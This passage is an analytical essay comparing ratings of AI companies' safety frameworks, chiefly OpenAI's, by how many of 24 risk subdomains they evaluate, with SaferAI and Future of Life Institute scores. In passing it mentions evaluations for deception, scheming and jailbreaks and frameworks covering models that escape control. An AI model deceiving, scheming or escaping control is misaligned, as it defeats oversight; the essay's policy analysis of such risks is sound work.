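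The fifth criterion probably excludes most of the repository's socioeconomic risks. Effects on jobs, inequality and creative work develop over years, and governments can respond. But a slow harm can still qualify if nobody could repair it. A government might take a decade to make itself impossible to remove through AI surveillance, and the result could be permanent. Power centralization (6.1) could therefore meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI hasn't explained why it left that risk out. Stelling and colleagues likewise criticize both OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria for including risks without explaining why the excluded risks fail them.

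Persuasion is a harder case for the critics. Coggins and colleagues point out that AI capabilities for persuasion have allegedly contributed to numerous deaths already, and that the European Union's AI Act prohibits deploying capabilities for manipulation. Both points suggest that the harm is serious, but neither shows that persuasion could cause thousands of deaths or another catastrophe. To show that OpenAI misapplied its criteria, the critics would need a plausible account of how persuasion could cause far greater harm, such as the collapse of a democracy.

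### Who decides what is in scope

The comparison with a fire plan has a weakness, because AI developers decide what counts as a severe risk, whereas a building's owner doesn't decide what counts as a fire. Developers sometimes change their minds, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion in 2025 after tracking it in 2023. The first version of OpenAI's framework also described a process for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that no one had identified yet. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI removed the emphasis on unknown unknowns from version 2, and that its score for identifying risks would otherwise have been higher.

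Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute also questioned the choice of risks. One thought that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't discuss how they had chosen the risks. Another complained that Meta's framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". These are individual reviewers' opinions, but they don't depend on the repository or its 24 categories. The experts the repository's team surveyed also saw catastrophic potential in far more subdomains than the companies evaluate, although the survey used a looser definition of catastrophe.

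OpenAI's point about the safety stack is convincing only to the extent that readers can find the rest of the stack. OpenAI named the other policies it relies on for persuasion, but its framework names none for most of the other missing subdomains. Coggins and colleagues' argument seems to imply that OpenAI should name the document that deals with each missing risk, though they do not ask for this. It would be a modest step, and OpenAI could take it without changing its threshold for severe harm.

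### Counting only the subdomains that could lead to catastrophe

A rater can respond to the scope objection by removing the less dangerous subdomains, but needs an independent view of which those are. The table below keeps Coggins and colleagues' ratings of OpenAI's framework and changes only which subdomains count. Two of the shorter lists come from the expert survey, and the shortest contains the four subdomains that best match the risks named in the European code (4.1, 4.2, 7.1 and 7.2).

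| Subdomains that count | OpenAI calls for evaluation | Evaluation or research |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| The 18 that experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | 3 of 18 (17%) | At least 5 of 18 (28%) |
| The five that stayed above 10% with modest safeguards | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| The four that match the European code | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

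Counting only the 18 subdomains that experts think could become catastrophic addresses the complaint about plagiarism and other lesser harms, but most of OpenAI's gaps remain. OpenAI calls for neither evaluation nor research on 18 subdomains, and at least 12 of those are also on the experts' list, including environmental harm, inequality, false information and the concentration of power. The framework's narrow scope can therefore excuse at most a third of the gaps, if the rater accepts the experts' list.

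The company could reject that view, since the survey's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion of losses spread over five years. It would probably prefer the list based on the European code, which gives a score three times as high. But that list contains the risks that regulators and companies already agree on, so it can't show whether they have overlooked any.

Using only the risks that OpenAI chose would be even worse, because OpenAI would score 100%, as would any company that promised to evaluate everything on its own list. A test limited to a framework's scope still needs a list of risks that the company did not write.

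A rater could instead keep all 24 subdomains and weight each by the experts' estimate of its chance of catastrophe. The three subdomains that OpenAI evaluates (4.2, 6.5 and 7.2) have estimates of about 21%, 14% and 21.5%, which add up to a weight of roughly 56. The survey's reports give individual figures for five others, which add another 81. Ten more have at least 10 each, and the lowest six have about 5 or more each, so the total is at least 268. OpenAI's weighted score is therefore no higher than about 21%.

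Weighting makes even less difference on the list of five, where OpenAI's score goes from 40% to 41%. The experts' averages are too close together to change a score much. The choice of list has a much larger effect, so anyone who publishes a scope-adjusted score should give the full 24-subdomain result beside it.

### Credit for a good reason

In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues accept the exclusion of a risk if the company justifies it well. They judge this with two criteria, which together make up a tenth of each company's overall score.

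The first criterion is whether a framework covers the main risks in the literature, with the repository given as an example of that literature. But for chatbots, the criterion lists only four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including automated AI research. A company scores higher if it breaks loss of control into parts or cites the research it used to choose its risks. A company that leaves out one of the four areas can satisfy this criterion only if it scores above 50% on the second.

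The second criterion concerns the reasons for leaving risks out. A strong reason must refer to academic research or scientific consensus, to the company's own threat modelling, disclosed in enough detail for others to follow, or to named outside experts and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues also credit a company for identifying risks it may monitor later and explaining what would make it start.

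The table gives the results for both, along with each company's score for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring.

| Company | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 20% |
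| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 28% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 23% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Coggins and colleagues score OpenAI's framework 12.5% for breadth, while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI score the same version 75%. Most of the difference comes from the length of the list of risks each group checks against. The SaferAI researchers cite the repository as a source of known risks, but they don't ask a company to cover privacy or jobs, or to explain why it hasn't. Their view of scope is closer to OpenAI's than to that of Coggins and colleagues.

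Stelling and colleagues are much less satisfied with the companies' reasons. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for justifying exclusions, and OpenAI's 50% falls just short of excusing its omission of manipulation. Cohere did give a reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons and models that act on their own. It argued that studies of whether these capabilities will emerge and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity". They gave Cohere only 10%, noting that it doesn't explain how it reached its decision or what would change it. A lack of good studies leaves the risks uncertain, and a company could just as well respond by investigating them.

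Google DeepMind's score on the exclusions criterion is puzzling. A company can qualify by covering all four areas and breaking down loss of control, since it then has no exclusions to justify. Stelling and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with both, yet they gave it only 10%. They describe scoring as partly subjective and disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Applying the same idea to all 24 subdomains would help OpenAI only slightly. The only other subdomain it gives a reason for excluding is 4.1, where it says persuasion falls outside its definition of severe harm. Its reason for not tracking nuclear weapons adds nothing, because 4.2 already has credit. If the rater fully accepts the persuasion argument, the score rises from 3 to 4 of 24, or from 6 to 7 if research counts. OpenAI gives no specific reason for the remaining 17 subdomains.

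OpenAI could fill those 17 boxes with one stock sentence each, and a careless rater might give full credit. The requirement for evidence is meant to prevent this. Even a weak reason would be more useful than none, because critics could argue with it. At present they have to guess whether OpenAI considers a risk too small, too slow, too hard to measure or another team's job.

The SaferAI scores also allow a rough check on whether breadth weakens protection against the worst dangers. If it did, companies that cover more areas should score lower for risk treatment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover the most and average 32.5% for treatment, well above the median of 21%. The six companies that scored 25% for coverage average about 20%, and Cohere, which covers the least, has 12%. But xAI and Magic score 50% for coverage and below 10% for treatment, so the pattern is loose.

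These figures show no trade-off, but they are weak evidence against one. Large developers have the resources to do more of everything, which may hide a trade-off. The criterion also only goes up to four areas, and a company that handles four easily might find twenty very hard.

### Counting everything a company publishes

If OpenAI's framework is one part of a larger system, a rater could assess the whole system. A rough version of that assessment is possible because Coggins and colleagues list the tests that OpenAI ran on its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. The tests for bias and fairness fit subdomain 1.1, those for disallowed content fit 1.2, and those for identifying people fit 2.1. Tests for jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, fit 2.2. Tests for hallucinations, or invented facts, fit 3.1, and those for deception and scheming fit 7.1.

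Adding these six to the three that OpenAI's framework already covers gives 9 of 24, or 37.5%. This is the most favourable result for OpenAI on the full list, and it supports the company's claim that it does more than the framework shows. Another rater might classify some tests differently. The other 15 subdomains, including overreliance, fraud, power centralization, inequality and environmental harm, still get no credit.

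Stelling and colleagues tried this broader approach and gave it up. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. The researchers then switched to safety frameworks alone, for three reasons. First, a framework commits a company to continuing work, while a report on one model may describe something the company did once. They give the example of Anthropic, which described open-ended testing for unknown harms in 2022. If the method doesn't appear in the company's current framework, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still uses it. Second, companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the largest ones. Third, reports vary in depth, even within the same company.

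Their reasons are good for a study of commitments, but they also mean that the result can't support claims about everything a company does. The choice of documents also changes the order of companies. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers evidence such as research, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The Future of Life Institute avoids this choice by grading companies separately on Safety Frameworks and Current Harms. For Safety Frameworks, reviewers use indicators that SaferAI developed to assess how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. For Current Harms, they consider results instead of promises. The evidence includes four sets of safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarks on AI-generated material, protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards, serious incidents, and military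 use.

Seven experts gave the grades, although not all of them graded every area. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence ran up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- |
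| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Separate grades show differences that a single score would hide. Meta's framework is better than its record. Reviewers praised its threat modelling but also pointed to a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework of their own and earned a D- mainly for signing outside commitments and having safety teams. Yet both did better on current harms than Meta, despite its detailed framework. A good plan for catastrophes therefore doesn't guarantee that a company handles everyday harm well, or vice versa.

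The separation also answers most of the fairness complaint, because a company doesn't lose marks on its framework for privacy failures. But neither grade covers some risks well. The institute acknowledges that its measure of current harm largely leaves out users' loss of independent thought, effects on education, the concentration of power and environmental damage, all of which are difficult to measure or to attribute to one company. Most frameworks also leave these out, because the harms develop too slowly or aren't severe enough to meet the threshold. The repository has a category for each of these harms except the effects on education, which could fit under several.

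The institute grades military use under Current Harms, however severe the harm. It cites a strike in the American campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, more than twice the number of deaths in California's definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, and that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Whatever the system's role was, a customer's approved use of a model can cause harm on that scale, while safety frameworks mostly cover misuse by criminals and terrorists, and models that escape control.

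### Where the two sides differ

Much of the dispute disappears once each side states its claim precisely. Coggins and colleagues want OpenAI to evaluate many more risks, but they don't ask it to apply the same safeguards to plagiarism as to biological weapons. OpenAI doesn't claim that bias and privacy are unimportant. Both could accept that OpenAI's framework commits it to evaluating risks in three of the 24 subdomains, and that the company tests for several others outside the framework.

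OpenAI and its critics do disagree about slow harm. OpenAI's criteria favour disasters that are sudden or irreversible, while its critics think that harms which spread gradually or combine with one another can be just as severe. Better measurement won't resolve this disagreement, because it depends partly on how much people trust governments and the public to respond in time. Someone who expects societies to adapt to mass unemployment, for example, will be comfortable leaving it out of a safety framework.

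Another objection is that the frameworks' method may not suit every risk. Testing a model against a threshold works reasonably well when the danger is that it could design a virus. It is hard to see what test would show that a model is about to concentrate power or widen inequality, because the effect depends on thousands of customers and on other companies' models. This argument is also a reconstruction, and it is stronger than the complaint that the list is too long. It suggests that some of the 24 subdomains need a different kind of commitment, such as publishing data on how businesses use a model to replace workers, but it doesn't justify making no commitment on them.

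The last disagreement is over whether critics must justify including a risk or companies must justify excluding it. Companies tend to treat a risk as out of scope until someone shows that it meets their criteria. Coggins and colleagues start from the repository's full list, so a risk that OpenAI doesn't prioritise counts as a gap. SaferAI takes a middle position, asking companies for reasons but only about four areas. OpenAI could test its side of the argument by publishing a page that lists the 24 subdomains and names the policy, test or reason for exclusion that applies to each. Most of that page would be easy to write if the company's safety stack is as complete as it implies.
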